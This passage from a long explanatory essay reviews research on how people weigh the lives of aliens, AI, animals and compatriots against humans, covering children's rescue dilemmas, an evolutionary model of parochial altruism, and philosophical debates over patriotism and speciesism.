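| Links a light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Recognises itself in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Has DNA with the same bases as human DNA | 12.2 |
| Has eyes side by side, like a human | 11.1 |
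| Has red blood | 10.9 |
| Has two limbs rather than five | 10.1 |
| Hides when caught stealing | 9.7 |

When the researchers repeated the experiment with 390 people, every sign except the number of limbs and hiding again had a reliable effect.

Surprisingly, participants valued a life about 60% more if the species had better colour vision, perhaps because they took it as evidence of richer experience. Leaving out the two signs of self-awareness, the more a sign convinced participants that a species was conscious, the more it raised the value they placed on that species' lives, with a correlation of 0.99 across the other six signs. This suggests that doubt about consciousness is a real reason for withholding concern. However, participants rated even these aliens as fairly conscious, at 72 out of 100 on average, so the experiment shows little about how they would treat something they thought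 might feel nothing.

Self-awareness did not fit this pattern. Recognising oneself in a mirror affected ratings of consciousness more than any other sign did, but it raised the value people placed on a species' lives less than good colour vision did. Hiding after a theft also made a species seem more conscious, but did not make people value its lives more. Perhaps the hiding seemed sly, which would fit the finding that people prefer to protect artificial beings that behave well. Mazor and colleagues note that these results are closer to utilitarian theories of moral status than to Kant's.

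Participants valued a life about 20% more if the species had human-like DNA, even though DNA has no obvious connection with how much a being suffers. People who saved the species with human-like DNA also thought it more conscious, while people who saved the other species saw no difference. Participants might have valued human-like DNA because they thought it made consciousness more likely, or they might have chosen first and adjusted their beliefs to match. The researchers tested the first explanation in a further experiment and found no evidence for it, although their abstract still presents beliefs about consciousness as part of the explanation.

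Mazor and colleagues suggest that this preference may put a hard limit on the moral status people will grant to AI. An exchange rate of 1.2 is weak evidence of such a limit, but a computer differs from a human far more than an alien with unusual DNA does.

All three groups of researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform whose users have unusual attitudes to AI. When Pauketat and colleagues also gave their 2024 survey to 1,510 Prolific users, these users expressed less moral concern for AI than the representative sample and saw less risk in it. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained very little of the gap in moral concern. Random assignment still makes the comparisons within each experiment informative, but the exchange rates could differ in the wider population.

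### Being human and being alive

An Atlan is alive but not human, while a machine is neither. In *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, Pauketat (2021) uses "substratism" to mean devaluing artificial beings because of what they are made of, and compares it to speciesism. A person could hold one prejudice without the other. She might flip a coin to decide whether to save a human or an Atlan, but save either before a silicon being with the same mind.

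In none of these experiments did people choose between a human and an AI that feels just as much. Ladak and colleagues compared machines only with other machines, Corion was not compared with a human, and Mazor's aliens were all living beings. Ladak and colleagues cite Nijssen and colleagues (2019), who found that people facing moral dilemmas were less willing to sacrifice human-looking robots than mechanical ones, and less willing to sacrifice beings that supposedly had emotions. But those comparisons do not measure how much people would still favour a human over a machine with equal feelings.

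Adding a machine to the Atlan dilemmas would help measure substratism. If more people put the human before an equally sentient and friendly machine than before an Atlan, the difference would suggest substratism. A choice between the Atlan and the machine would test for it more directly, because favouring humans could not affect the answer.

Participants would first have to believe that the machine could feel. Caviola and colleagues could exclude the few people who rejected the premise in their work on chimpanzees, but researchers studying machines might have to exclude a quarter of the sample or more, which could leave participants who are unusually sympathetic to AI.

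## What children's choices and evolutionary models say about the origins of favouritism

Most American adults would save a human before a chimpanzee with the same mental abilities. If people are born with this preference, or acquire it very early, young children should share it. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021) tested this prediction with 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults.

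The researchers told the children that two boats were sinking, that nobody on board could swim and that they could save only one boat. If a choice was too hard, children could say they couldn't decide. They practised on a choice between one bike and ten pens, then chose between people and dogs and between people and pigs, in numbers from one to 100. The adults answered the same questions online.

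| Choice | Who chose | Save the human | Save the animal | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | Children | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| One human or one dog | Adults | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| One human or one pig | Children | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| One human or one pig | Adults | 93% | 3% | 4% |

With 100 dogs in one boat and one human in the other, 71% of children chose to save the dogs, while 61% of adults chose to save the human. The claim in the paper's abstract that "almost all adults" chose the human overstates the result for dogs. Children valued pigs less than dogs, but most still chose to save ten pigs over one human.

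The researchers combined each person's choices into a score from about −15 (always putting the animals first) to 15 (always putting the humans first). When the animals were dogs, adults averaged 9.9 and children 0.2. The children's average was near zero because those who regularly spent time with dogs averaged −2.3 and the others 2.4, so it doesn't mean that a typical child valued a dog and a human equally.

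Children and adults gave similar ratings of how smart humans, dogs and pigs are and how much each can feel, so a higher opinion of animals' minds does not explain why children favoured animals. The children were also not just picking the larger number, since the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those who would have saved ten plates before a person. In a second study, 61 children and 64 adults predicted what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. Children again put humans first much less than adults did, so their choices seem to reflect their view of what is right and not only their fondness for dogs.

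### Separating species from intelligence

Children might put humans first less than adults do because they care less about species or because they care less about intelligence. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations with a story about magical snow. The snow made some people and some monkeys very smart, and others much less smart. Smart people and smart monkeys were equally smart, and the less smart people and monkeys were also matched. All of them could feel the same pain and emotions and survive on their own.

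The participants were 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. The children were aged 6 to 10. The table gives the percentage who saved the person minus the percentage who saved the monkey, so a negative number means more participants saved the monkey.

| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or less smart monkey | 77 | −12 | 71 | 27 |
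| Smart person or equally smart monkey | 62 | 14 | 60 | 18 |
| Less smart person or equally less smart monkey | 58 | −3 | 56 | 22 |
| Less smart person or smart monkey | 16 | −5 | 16 | −19 |
| Smart person or even smarter monkey | 20 | −41 | 9 | −45 |

In *Becoming Speciesist*, adults in both countries strongly favoured the person when the person and the monkey were equally smart. Children favoured the person far less, and none of their four figures for these choices clearly differs from zero after allowing for the number of tests. Species itself therefore seems to matter less to children than to adults.

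The researchers caution that how much people value intelligence may also change with age. American adults clearly preferred to save the smarter of two people, but American children had no preference. Spanish children did prefer the smarter person, almost as strongly as Spanish adults did. This difference may be due more to age than to culture, because the American children were 6.7 years old on average and the Spanish children were 8.5.

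A group of children who answered at random would also score about zero and so look impartial. The children in these experiments were not answering entirely at random, because the researchers excluded those who misunderstood the story, and the rest clearly preferred the even smarter monkey to the smart person, though some may just have liked the idea of such a monkey. But the children's views seem to have been less settled than those of adults. Adults with higher scores on the Speciesism Scale were more likely to save the person, while children's scores did not predict their choices. Spanish children also did not reliably save five less smart people before one smart person, although Spanish adults did.

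The Spanish participants also chose between one person and five monkeys, and children and adults did not differ reliably. Even the adults were almost evenly divided when the person and the monkeys were all less smart. Their preference for humans was surprisingly weak compared with that of the Americans who saved one person before 100 dogs.

### When the preference appears

Wilks and colleagues found no clear increase between ages 5 and 9 in children's tendency to put humans first in either of their two studies. They suggest that adults' strong preference for humans develops in adolescence, when young people learn how their society uses animals for food and experiments. Before that, many city children know animals mainly as pets and cartoon characters.

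Some research on other tasks supports the idea that favouritism towards humans grows with age. According to *Becoming Speciesist*, Neldner and colleagues found that 5-year-olds placed more animals at the centre of their moral circle than 10-year-olds did, and McGuire, Fry and Faber found that adolescents rank animals especially low. But the boat experiments included nobody between 11 and 17, so they cannot show when the preference for saving humans becomes strong.

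A preference that appears late is not necessarily learned, since unlearned traits such as beards also appear late. Differences between cultures are better evidence of learning. For example, people in some places eat dogs, and people in others revere cows. But these differences concern which animals people value, and every culture could still put humans above all of them. The experiments cover only Western countries.

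Children favour their own group over other groups of humans much earlier. Psychologists have studied this with minimal-group experiments, which Henri Tajfel pioneered around 1970. Researchers divide people into groups by something trivial, such as a coin toss, and observe whether they treat members of their own group better. The groups have no history or quarrel, so any favouritism must come from membership itself or from what people expect of fellow members. Wilks and colleagues cite work by Buttelmann and Böhm (2014) indicating that children show such favouritism as early as preschool age.

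A child may therefore favour a stranger who happens to be on her team several years before she reliably puts a human before a dog, possibly because she doesn't yet think of humans as a team. The family dog lives in her house and plays with her, while the person in the boat is a stranger. On this account, the tendency to favour one's own group comes early, and the idea that all humans belong to one group and animals do not develops later. The lower scores of children who spend time with dogs fit this account. But children in minimal-group experiments do not decide who lives or dies, so the difference in timing may partly come from differences between the tasks.

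### How generosity and hostility could evolve together

If favouring one's group appears so early, natural selection may have helped produce it. It is puzzling how selection could favour sacrifice for the group, because people who make sacrifices should leave fewer children than those who let others make them. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) proposed that generosity within groups and hostility between them might each die out without the other, but survive together through war. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, trace this idea back to Darwin.

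In their model, a person inherits two traits. An altruist helps her own group at a cost to herself, and a parochial person is hostile to other groups. Combining these traits gives four types of people:

| Type | Contributes to the group | Gains from peaceful contact with outsiders | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
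| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

The parochial non-altruist dislikes outsiders but will not risk his life for anyone. Only parochial altruists fight.

Altruism on its own reduces the altruist's payoff. Each altruist gives up 0.01 units to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of her generation in the group share equally. Her own share is about 0.0008, so she loses about 0.009 by contributing. If everybody contributes, each person gains 0.01, but anyone who stops contributing does better still. People with higher payoffs have more children, so altruists become rarer within every group.

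Hostility on its own is also a disadvantage. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant person in the other group, or up to 0.026 in total. Parochial people gain nothing, so they become rarer too.

A meeting between two groups is more likely to turn hostile the more parochial people there are in either group. The chance of hostility is one minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other are parochial altruists, and everyone else is tolerant, the chance is 1 − (0.4 × 0.6), or 76%.

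Hostility leads to war only if one side has a good chance of winning. Choi and Bowles set the probability that hostility leads to war equal to the difference in the groups' shares of fighters, which is 20% here, so the overall chance of war is about 15%. If war breaks out, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the group with more fighters wins, half of the survivors in the losing group also die (2.5 times the 20% difference), and the winners' children fill the vacant places. Otherwise the war is a draw and no one else dies.

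A parochial altruist would usually have more children as any of the other types, even though her group would then be more likely to lose. Her type can still spread because groups with many fighters replace groups with few. Since evenly matched groups avoid war, most parochial altruists who fight are on the stronger side, against a group with fewer people like them. The benefits of victory therefore go disproportionately to other parochial altruists. In the model, this can happen even if people don't favour close relatives or seek out partners of their own type.

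This is why neither trait does well without the other. Tolerant altruists help one another, but they don't conquer other groups, and in the model, mutual help alone does not make a group grow. Non-altruists then multiply within the group. A group of parochial non-altruists gives up the gains from trade and has nobody willing to fight.

Choi and Bowles simulated 20 such groups over many thousands of generations, with settings meant to resemble the conditions of early human foragers. A quarter of each generation moved to a randomly chosen group. The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could switch between the states in fewer than 200 generations,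 or about 5,000 years.

In the model's warlike state, war killed 3.6% of the population in each generation. That is not implausibly high, since it is less than a third of one estimate based on archaeology and studies of foragers. Parochial altruists did less well when groups were larger or when more people moved between them, because groups became more alike and conquest made less difference.

An experiment in Papua New Guinea by Bernhard, Fehr and Fischbacher (2006) found the kind of behaviour this history might have produced. Participants gave more to people who spoke their own language. They could also pay to punish someone who had been ungenerous to a third person. When the victim belonged to their own language group, they punished outsiders more harshly than insiders. But people could have learned such loyalties from their parents and neighbours, so the experiment supports the model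 only weakly.

### Doubts about the model

Choi and Bowles acknowledge that there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist. They show only that such genes could have spread through war if they existed. Other explanations of human cooperation don't require war. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* describes two, in which people came to cooperate because they needed help raising children or finding food.

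The model also treats a parochial person as someone who both refuses peaceful exchange and makes war more likely, but real people may do one without the other. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* points out that joining a conflict often both helps a person's own group and harms the other, so her motive is hard to identify. A soldier who fights because it is the only way to protect his village may not want to hurt anyone. When people also had a chance to help the other group, they were less inclined to harm it.

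Meta-analytic evidence and the cooperation game played in 42 nations also suggest that people mostly favour insiders without setting out to harm outsiders. This is evidence against using the model's warlike state to describe people today. The model could still be right about the past, because small-stakes games with strangers are very unlike a fight over land during a drought.

In the model, parents pass on generosity and hostility to outsiders independently. It predicts only that both traits will be common in the same population, not that the most generous individuals will be the most hostile. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* notes that earlier games had tested whether altruism predicts harm to outsiders, but not whether parochial preferences have a separate role.

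The simulation is also hard to apply to nations because its groups are so small. Each has 26 adults of one generation, or about 78 people in all, while a nation may have millions who never meet. Evolution might have produced a readiness to favour one's own group, but someone still has to teach children to see their nation as that group.

The model is even less useful for explaining why people put humans before animals. It concerns deadly conflict between groups of humans, in which a dog might well be an ally. The introduction to *Becoming Speciesist* suggests that favouring one's own species may have strengthened kinship bonds and cooperation. But our ancestors could have gained those advantages by favouring their own band, without caring about humans in general. This fits the finding that children favour their own group early and their species only later.

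### Why an origin does not settle the moral question

If Choi and Bowles are right that people favour their own group because groups that did so wiped out their neighbours, that origin neither justifies the preference nor shows that it is wrong. Parents' love for their children presumably also evolved because loving parents left more descendants, and few people think worse of it for that reason.

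The origin of a feeling can still weaken an argument that relies on it, such as the argument that compatriots must matter more because almost everyone feels that they do. If people would have this feeling whether or not it was correct, because it helped their ancestors win wars, then it is poor evidence that compatriots matter more. The claim would need other support, such as an argument about what citizens owe one another.

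The same caution applies to children. Their choices don't show that they see animals fairly until adults corrupt them. The Spanish children did not reliably save five people before one smart person, and nobody concludes from this that numbers don't matter. Adults may favour humans because they learned a prejudice, or because they learned something true about what a human loses by dying.

An evolved preference need not be permanent. Choi and Bowles write that teaching and other experiences can redirect or even override human parochialism, and that any conclusion about people today would have to account for this. Countries' histories of kinship and democracy may be part of that experience, although the evidence linking them to the treatment of foreigners is weak. A learned preference can also be very hard to change. Most adults cannot lose the accent they learned as children, while glasses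 easily correct inherited short sight.

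## Whether favouring compatriots can be justified

Most people who gave a compatriot more money in the Gallup survey also thought it was right to do so. Philosophers who disagree usually begin their arguments with the case of people dying far away.

### The case for impartial concern

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote about nine million refugees from East Bengal who lacked food, shelter and medical care. Britain had given them £14.75 million, while its unrecoverable spending on the supersonic airliner Concorde already exceeded £275 million. His argument has three steps:

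1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent much of this suffering by giving up things that matter far less, such as new clothes they don't need.

It follows that they ought to give the money away, and that keeping it is wrong.

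To support the second step, Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning, and says he ought to wade in even though his clothes will get muddy. He argues that it makes no difference whether the child is ten yards away or ten thousand miles away, because nobody who accepts impartiality can discriminate against a person merely for being far away. He grants that we may understand a neighbour's needs better and be better placed to help, but he thinks fast transport and relief workers on the spot have largely removed this advantage.

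Distance is not the same as nationality, however, since a Finn may live in Australia and a Russian just across the border from Finland. In *Outsiders* (2004), Singer writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has disputed his claim about distance. His critics say instead that we have special duties to family, friends, neighbours and fellow citizens.

The second step allows this reply because Singer counts doing something "wrong in itself" as a sacrifice. If neglecting a compatriot breaks a special duty, then helping a foreigner instead may mean sacrificing something of comparable importance. Singer's argument therefore counts against favouring compatriots only if nationality creates no such duty, or only a weak one.

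Nussbaum (1994), in *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*, gives a reason to think that favouring compatriots can't be justified. She argues that people owe one another respect because they can reason and make moral choices, which humans everywhere can do. Where someone is born is an accident, so she thinks nationality should not become a barrier between people. She asks why Americans should regard people from China as their fellows when those people live in the United States but not when they live in China. She also warns that someone who says "I am an Indian first" has no principled objection to others who say that they are Hindus first and Indians second.

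Boston Review's *Neglecting History*, a reply to her essay, objects that she dismisses people's birthplaces too casually. The objection has some force, because children don't choose their parents either, yet few people conclude that parents owe their own children nothing extra. Birthplace is an accident, so nobody deserves a better life for having been born in Finland, but the relationships people are born into may still create duties.

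Nussbaum thinks parents may give their own children far more care than they give others, even though their own are no more important, because children generally do better this way. In her view, special care for one's own country needs the same kind of justification, one that anybody in the world could accept.

### Morality learnt within a community

MacIntyre (1984), in *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, considers a defence of partiality that doesn't need everybody's agreement. He defines patriotism as a loyalty that only a nation's own members can have. Someone who supports France because it champions civilisation is not a patriot in this sense, since a Peruvian could support France for the same reason. The defence rests on three claims:

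- People can learn moral rules only in the form that some particular community gives them.
- What justifies those rules is the good things that people enjoy in the life of that community.
- People generally become and remain moral only because the community around them supports them and expects it of them.

If all three are true, a person cut off from her community will probably lose her grip on morality. Loyalty to the community is then a precondition of being moral and not simply a bias that morality should correct. MacIntyre presents the argument as conditional and does not say that the three claims are true.

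He also gives the obvious reply that where people learn morality is as irrelevant to its content as where they learn mathematics. A Finnish child can count Peruvian apples even though she learned to count in a Finnish school. Similarly, a child who learns not to hit her classmates can later understand that hitting hurts foreigners too. The defence also seems to pick out the wrong group. Families, schools and neighbours do most of the teaching, so the defence could support loyalty to a village more easily than loyalty to a nation.

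The objection that MacIntyre takes most seriously is that patriotism is dangerous. A patriot can oppose her government, or even plot to overthrow it, but she cannot give up on the nation itself, which MacIntyre describes as a project carried on from the past into the future. His example is Adam von Trott, a German patriot whom the Nazis executed after the failed 1944 attempt to kill Hitler. Trott worked inside Germany to replace Hitler because he wanted to save the German state from destruction. He had to appear loyal to the Nazi cause, and he unavoidably strengthened it. MacIntyre concedes that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger".

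He makes a matching charge against impartial morality, that it leaves social ties too open to criticism. He argues that every state needs soldiers who will risk their lives without first judging each war impartially, so a country of consistent impartialists could not defend itself. This may be true, but it shows only that states need such loyalty, not that it is justified, since an army fighting an unjust war needs it just as much.

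### Nations as ethical communities

David Miller's defence begins with relationships that people value for their own sake. In *Reasonable Partiality Towards Compatriots*, he argues that special duties are an essential part of some of these relationships. A man who never did anything extra for his friends, for example, would hardly count as a friend. The relationship must also not be based on injustice, which rules out loyalty among gangsters. Miller thinks nations meet both conditions, and that a shared identity also helps citizens deliberate together and achieve social justice.

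*In Defence of Nationality* (1993) describes a nation as a community that exists because its members believe they belong together. On this account, a nation also has a history, a territory and distinct traits, and it acts as a group. The paper accepts that national identities are always partly mythical.

The comparison with friendship is open to the objection that we have personal relations with only a tiny fraction of our compatriots, a point that *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* attributes to the philosopher Nils Holtug. The paper distinguishes an "imaginary" community from an "imagined" one. Banknotes, for example, have value only because people believe they do, but they can still buy bread. A nation could likewise be real even though most of its members never meet. But it doesn't follow that these strangers owe one another anything like what friends do.

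Miller's defence is also hard to apply to citizens who feel no national identity. The Finnish tax inspector, for example, thinks she owes Finnish pensioners something only because they paid for her schooling.

A more serious problem is that outsiders bear much of the burden. Two friends who value their friendship have good reason to make sacrifices for each other, but it is less clear why their friendship should allow them not to help a stranger in greater need. *Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism* describes this conflict between concern for equality, which favours the neediest person, and special responsibility, which favours the closest.

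Miller reduces the conflict by limiting what outsiders can claim. In *The cosmopolitan strikes back*, Holtug (2011) summarises Miller's view as being that justice requires equality within a nation but only sufficiency beyond it. On this view, a poor Finn could complain that other Finns have much more than he does, while a Peruvian could complain only if he did not have enough. This compromise seems reasonable between two fairly rich countries, but much less so when millions of people do not have enough.

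### Shared institutions

Fellow citizens also live under one state, whether or not they feel any attachment to one another. In the undergraduate thesis *Patriotic Bias and Institutional Coercion*, Hoogvliet (2011) rejects the arguments that the nation has intrinsic value and that it is like a family, and looks instead for an impartial defence of favouring compatriots.

One such defence starts from coercion. A state forces people to obey its laws and pay its taxes, so it owes them a justification. A poor citizen could reasonably object to property laws that leave her far poorer than her neighbours. The state must therefore limit inequality among those it governs, but it has no such duty to people it does not govern.

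Another version holds that citizens owe one another a fair return because they jointly pay for courts, schools and flood defences. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Goodin (1988) tests a model of this kind, which treats a country as a society for mutual benefit, and finds that it picks out the wrong people for special treatment. Foreign workers may contribute for decades without receiving the full benefits of citizenship. Some people with severe disabilities from birth will never contribute as much as they receive, so the model implies that a country should exclude them, which few people would accept.

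The argument from coercion accounts better for disabled people, because they have to obey the law too. But both versions favour residents, who are not always compatriots. They give a Peruvian nurse who pays taxes in Helsinki a stronger claim on Finland than a Finn who has spent forty years in Lima. States also coerce outsiders when armed guards turn them back at the border, so if coercion creates a claim, refugees have one too.

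Even if these problems can be solved, the argument about coercion explains why citizens should be more equal to one another, not why a small benefit to a citizen should come before a foreigner's life. Its supporters also disagree about what foreigners can claim. Thomas Nagel, the best known of them, holds that we have only duties of charity to people in other states, according to the Carnegie Council, an American international ethics organisation. Another supporter could think that rich states must first help everyone meet their basic needs.

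### Special duties as assigned responsibilities

Goodin's own defence uses the example of a crowded beach. Everyone there has a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but if hundreds of people rushed into the sea, they would get in one another's way and more might drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Her special duty to the swimmer comes entirely from her appointment, and it is only a practical way of carrying out a duty that everybody has. Hospitals assign each patient to a particular doctor for similar reasons.

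Goodin thinks citizenship works in the same way, by giving each person a state to protect them. Nussbaum similarly thinks that politics, like child care, goes badly if everyone feels equally responsible for everyone else. Singer's point about knowing a neighbour's needs also fits, since it is a reason to assign local work to local people.

Goodin's defence has unusual consequences. If a hospital forgot to assign a patient to a doctor, all its doctors would be responsible for that patient. Similarly, Goodin argues that all states are jointly responsible for refugees and for people whose own state cannot or will not protect them. On his view, a state with too few resources to look after its people should also receive more. Since many people lack effective protection, he concludes that giving priority to compatriots is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong in the world as it is.

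Goodin's argument therefore offers little support for ordinary patriotism. Defenders of patriotism may also object that he misdescribes their motive, because they help compatriots out of loyalty and not as part of a worldwide division of labour. He could accept that loyalty motivates them and still deny that it creates the duty to help.

A practical worry is that bad governments will neglect their people if they expect others to step in. Finley, writing about Singer's principle, argues that those who fail to do their share are unfair to those who do it for them. But this is a complaint against the governments, and their citizens still need help.

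### A rescue and a tax

Two invented cases show how much these defences differ. In one, a Finnish tourist on a Spanish beach sees a Finn and a Peruvian, both strangers, drowning side by side and can save only one. In the other, Finland's finance minister has €10 million of tax revenue, which could save two lives in Finnish hospitals or 200 lives by preventing malaria abroad. None of these philosophers discusses exactly these cases, so the table shows what their arguments seem to imply.

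| View | Drowning Finn or Peruvian | Two lives at home or 200 abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Singer's impartiality | Flip a coin | Abroad |
| Patriotism as MacIntyre describes it | Save the Finn | Probably at home |
| Miller's ethical community | May save the Finn | Depends on the extra weight for compatriots |
| Shared institutions | Flip a coin | At home, unless basic needs come first |
| Goodin's assigned responsibility | Flip a coin | Abroad, if the patients' own state cannot protect them |

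The tourist on the beach is not acting for the Finnish state, and nobody has assigned her to protect Finns, so shared institutions and assigned responsibility give her little or no reason to prefer the Finn. Even a lifeguard would be responsible for everyone swimming there, whatever their nationality. Only the tie of belonging to the same nation could decide whom the tourist saves, and since both swimmers are in equal need, even a very slight preference would be enough.

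To prefer saving two Finns, the minister would have to give each Finnish life more than 100 times the weight of a foreign one. If she applied the rough weight of 1.67 from the Gallup survey to lives, she would send the money abroad. So even if partiality towards compatriots is reasonable, it does not follow that spending the money at home is reasonable.

But the minister also has duties the tourist lacks. She is spending money the state forced people in Finland to pay, and her job is to look after them. This could justify some public spending that would look like favouritism in a private person, and it fits the finding that French respondents gave outsiders less through the state than from their own money. Goodin's view also leaves her some freedom. It places the duty to help unprotected people on all states together, so Finland could do its share and spend the rest at home.

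MacIntyre's patriot and Miller's co-national give their compatriots' interests more weight in their own decisions. Like species-relativists, they need not believe that their own group is worth more. Whether a similar defence could cover a whole species is a separate question. Under the argument from shared institutions, citizens have extra claims on one another, but their suffering does not count for more. Goodin gives compatriots no extra weight and only specifies whom each state should look after first.

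### Duties not to harm foreigners

Most of these defences limit what people may do for their compatriots. Miller, for example, holds that a state must not violate foreigners' basic rights, even to benefit its own citizens greatly, but may give its citizens' interests more weight when deciding whom to help. So the minister might be allowed to fund Finnish hospitals before malaria nets, but she could not test a dangerous drug on foreigners to save Finns.

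Goodin goes further and argues that states must sometimes treat foreigners better than their own citizens. A state may dam a river that lies wholly within its territory, even if citizens downstream lose water, but it may not dam a river if this takes water from foreigners across a border. It can also conscript its citizens, but not foreigners. American law capped the damages that nuclear plant operators had to pay after an accident, but international law would not have recognised this cap if the fallout had reached Canada.

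These examples are a problem for the view that nationality strengthens every duty, because duties not to harm compatriots would then have to be stronger too. Goodin explains the examples by arguing that a state may burden its citizens as part of promoting their interests overall, but has no such responsibility to promote the interests of foreigners. However, he uses law as a rough guide to morality, and states may have agreed to such rules partly because other states can retaliate.

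The patriotism that MacIntyre describes has no firm limit of this kind. When two communities need the same land or fuel to survive, it requires members of each to be willing to go to war for their own community. He leaves open whether a universal moral law could restrain it. Most people seem to want such restraint, since respondents in the survey by Bai and colleagues cared far more about preventing harm to foreigners than about sharing benefits with them.

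A duty not to harm can still require a great deal. Nussbaum points out that air crosses national boundaries, and she doubts that the whole world could live as Americans do without an ecological disaster. If a rich country's pollution ruins harvests abroad, paying for the damage is compensation, not generosity. A government could owe that money even if it were entitled to put its own citizens first in everything else.

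## Whether favouring humans can be justified, and whether the comparison with nations holds

Singer denies that distance limits our duties to other people, and he denies that species limits our concern for other beings. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, he repeats his charge that people discount the interests of sentient animals merely because they aren't human, and that this bias resembles racism and sexism in important ways. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, sets out the argument behind the charge:

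1. We should give like interests equal consideration.
2. If so, equal interests should count the same whether humans or non-humans have them.
3. Therefore, equal interests should count the same whether humans or non-humans have them.

Equal consideration does not require equal treatment. A pig has no interest in voting, so a country that denies pigs the vote does them no harm. Two interests are equal if satisfying them would do each being the same amount of good. Jaquet imagines a pig who benefits as much from wallowing in mud as a man does from listening to Chopin. A speciesist still gives the man's interest more weight because he is human.

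The usual reply is that humans' interests matter more because humans can reason, talk and plan. But any ability demanding enough to exclude pigs and dogs also excludes newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive impairments. Anyone who relies on such an ability must either accept that these humans have no greater claim on us than animals with similar minds, or admit that species was the real reason. *Study Guide Peter Singer's Animal Liberation* calls this the argument from marginal cases and quotes an early version by Jeremy Bentham, who observed in 1789 that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby.

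One could justify favouring babies over animals because babies will learn to reason, but a person with severe and irreversible brain damage has no such potential. Singer therefore asks whether scientists who experiment on an animal would do the same to a human at an equal or lower mental level. If they would not, he concludes that they are biased towards their own species. People could also be consistent by treating those humans as badly as they treat animals. Almost nobody would accept that, so in practice the argument counts against how people treat animals.

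### Whether equal interests always count equally

The philosopher Shelly Kagan once found Singer's charge compelling but came to doubt it. His objection, as Jaquet reconstructs it, concerns the word "like" in the first premise. If like interests are those whose satisfaction does equal good, the premise seems to have exceptions. Many people think an innocent prisoner's misery matters more than the equal misery of a prisoner who deserves his punishment for a horrible crime. If like interests are instead alike in every morally relevant way, the premise is hard to deny, but a speciesist can then say that a human's interest and a pig's are not alike, because being human is morally relevant.

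Singer replies that he meant equal good, and that we can justify punishing the guilty because it deters crime. Jaquet points out that deterrence explains why we should punish them, but not why their pain should count for less. Parents who put their own children first are another apparent exception. Singer could weaken the premise so that equal interests matter equally in themselves but special duties are allowed. The weaker premise would also allow species-relativism, the view that humans owe one another extra concern without being worth more.

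Singer has a separate argument for the premise. Humans differ in every ability, so he thinks they can be equal only in the sense that their equal interests deserve equal consideration. Jaquet answers that a rule covering only human interests would explain human equality just as well. To extend the rule to pigs, Singer would already have to assume that species doesn't matter.

These objections show that Singer's argument should not convince a committed speciesist, but they don't show that its conclusion is false. Jaquet himself thinks speciesism is wrong, for a different reason. He argues that we should not give someone's interests less weight because of a merely biological property, meaning a feature of the body that implies nothing about the mind, such as skin colour or sex. Belonging to the human species is also merely biological, since some humans have less developed minds than some animals.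 He quotes James Rachels's discussion of a science-fiction story in which human pupils bully a teacher from Mars, whose mind is just like a human's. The teacher's different body hardly seems a good reason to treat him with less respect.

Parenthood looks like a counterexample because it is biological and seems to matter morally. Jaquet replies that raising the child is what matters. A mother with one biological and one adopted child should not give more weight to the biological child's interests.

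Some philosophers reply that being human is a social property, not a biological one. Jaquet answers that a human who grew up in complete isolation would belong to the species but not to any human community. His argument rules out giving humans extra weight just for being human, but it leaves open whether a human can have more at stake than a hen because their minds differ.

### Being a person, or having been able to be one

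Kagan tries to explain why a human with a severe cognitive impairment matters more than an animal with a similar mind, without appealing to species as such. McMahan's *On 'Modal Personism'* summarises the proposal. Kagan counts as a person anyone who is self-conscious and at least minimally rational, so an intelligent Atlan would qualify, and he gives persons a higher status than non-persons. A human who is not a person might have become one if her brain had developed normally, whereas a dog never could have. Kagan calls her a modal person, and thinks this lost possibility gives her a higher status than the dog.

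It is unclear why a lost possibility should matter. A woman who could have become a doctor but did not has no right to prescribe medicine. Kagan could reply that his argument is about what kind of being someone is, not what skills they have, but he would then need to explain why the kind matters.

McMahan accepts the possibility for the sake of argument and raises three other problems:

- Some humans lack the genes for a brain that could support reasoning. If they could not have existed with different genes, they could never have been persons. Kagan's own intuition is that such a human would have no higher status than an animal with a similar mind. His view therefore doesn't protect every impaired human.
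- Kagan counts only those who can no longer become persons. But this seems to rank a baby born without most of its brain above a healthy newborn, which McMahan finds impossible to believe.
- If Kagan also includes those who may still become persons, a late foetus could matter more than a severely impaired adult. Dogs could also qualify if scientists developed a gene therapy that gradually made them as intelligent as people.

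Kagan can avoid the last problem by excluding future possibilities, but McMahan sees no good reason to think that a lost possibility matters more than one still open. *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021) adds that our intuitions support Kagan's view less than they first seem to.

Kagan also claims that most people already hold this view and are therefore not speciesists. *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism* defends a version of the view but rejects his argument for this claim. The experiments with extraterrestrials also count against the claim. Atlans with advanced minds are persons, so someone who held only Kagan's view would have no reason to put an equally intelligent human first. More than half of the American participants put the human first.

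### What is typical of a species

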